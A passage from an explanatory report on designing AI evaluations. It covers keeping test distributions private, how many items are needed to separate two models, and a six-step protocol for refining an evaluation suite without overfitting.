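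Hiding the distribution that test items are drawn from makes it harder to train for the kinds of item that are common in it, such as competition-style mathematics. Stanford AIMS Lab argues that this requires choosing the items at random and revealing few of them, which makes scores less precise. Its rule of thumb for telling two AI models apart is to use at least $4\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ items, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score on one item and $\Delta$ is the gap between the models. For pass-or-fail items with a pass rate near 50%, $\sigma$ is 0.5, so a 5-point gap takes 400 items and a 2-point gap takes 2,500. The more items developers see, the more they learn about the distribution. Evaluators can make that knowledge outdated by continually adding kinds of task that the test had covered too little, for example after users report failures.

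A secret distribution also requires more trust, because outsiders can't judge whether it represents the quality fairly. If the quality were hidden too, the public wouldn't know what the score meant, and developers would have no legitimate target. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore recommends publishing a precise description of the quality and some practice tests, while keeping the real items and their distribution private. If an AI model does much worse on the private test than its practice score predicts, its developers may have trained it for the practice test. Mercor's private version of GDPval allowed such a comparison. But a gap can also mean that the two tests measure different things. Stanford AIMS Lab presents the scheme as a goal, not a finished theory.

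### A protocol for refining a suite

Someone refining an evaluation suite can combine these methods in six steps:

1. Log every revision, with the cases that prompted it and the scores before and after. Include abandoned versions, because the risk of overfitting depends on how many the designers tried. Troost and colleagues offer a twelve-step set of questions for documenting such choices.
2. Reserve whole kinds of case before the first revision, such as a type of fault or a family of AI models, and give them to someone who is not working on the suite. This has a price. With four of 14 faults reserved, even a perfect result leaves an upper bound of 53% on the miss rate.
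3. Freeze the items, prompts, thresholds and grading instructions, along with the exact version of any AI model used as a grader.
4. Forecast the result for each reserved kind in writing, with a range, and decide what would count as failure. Add a simple forecast for comparison, such as no change from the last AI model, which OpenAI's simulation did not beat.
5. Score the reserved cases once, after confirming that any planted faults really show. Give each kind its own result, and base the margin of error on the number of kinds, not the number of copies. Independent assessors, like those at CASP, make the result easier to trust.
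6. Retire the reserved cases as a test once the designers have seen the results. The cases can then help with tuning. In three North American river basins, Arsenault (2018) found that calibrating on the full record gave more robust simulations than keeping some years back for validation. The revised suite needs new reserved cases, because the old result applies only to the frozen version.
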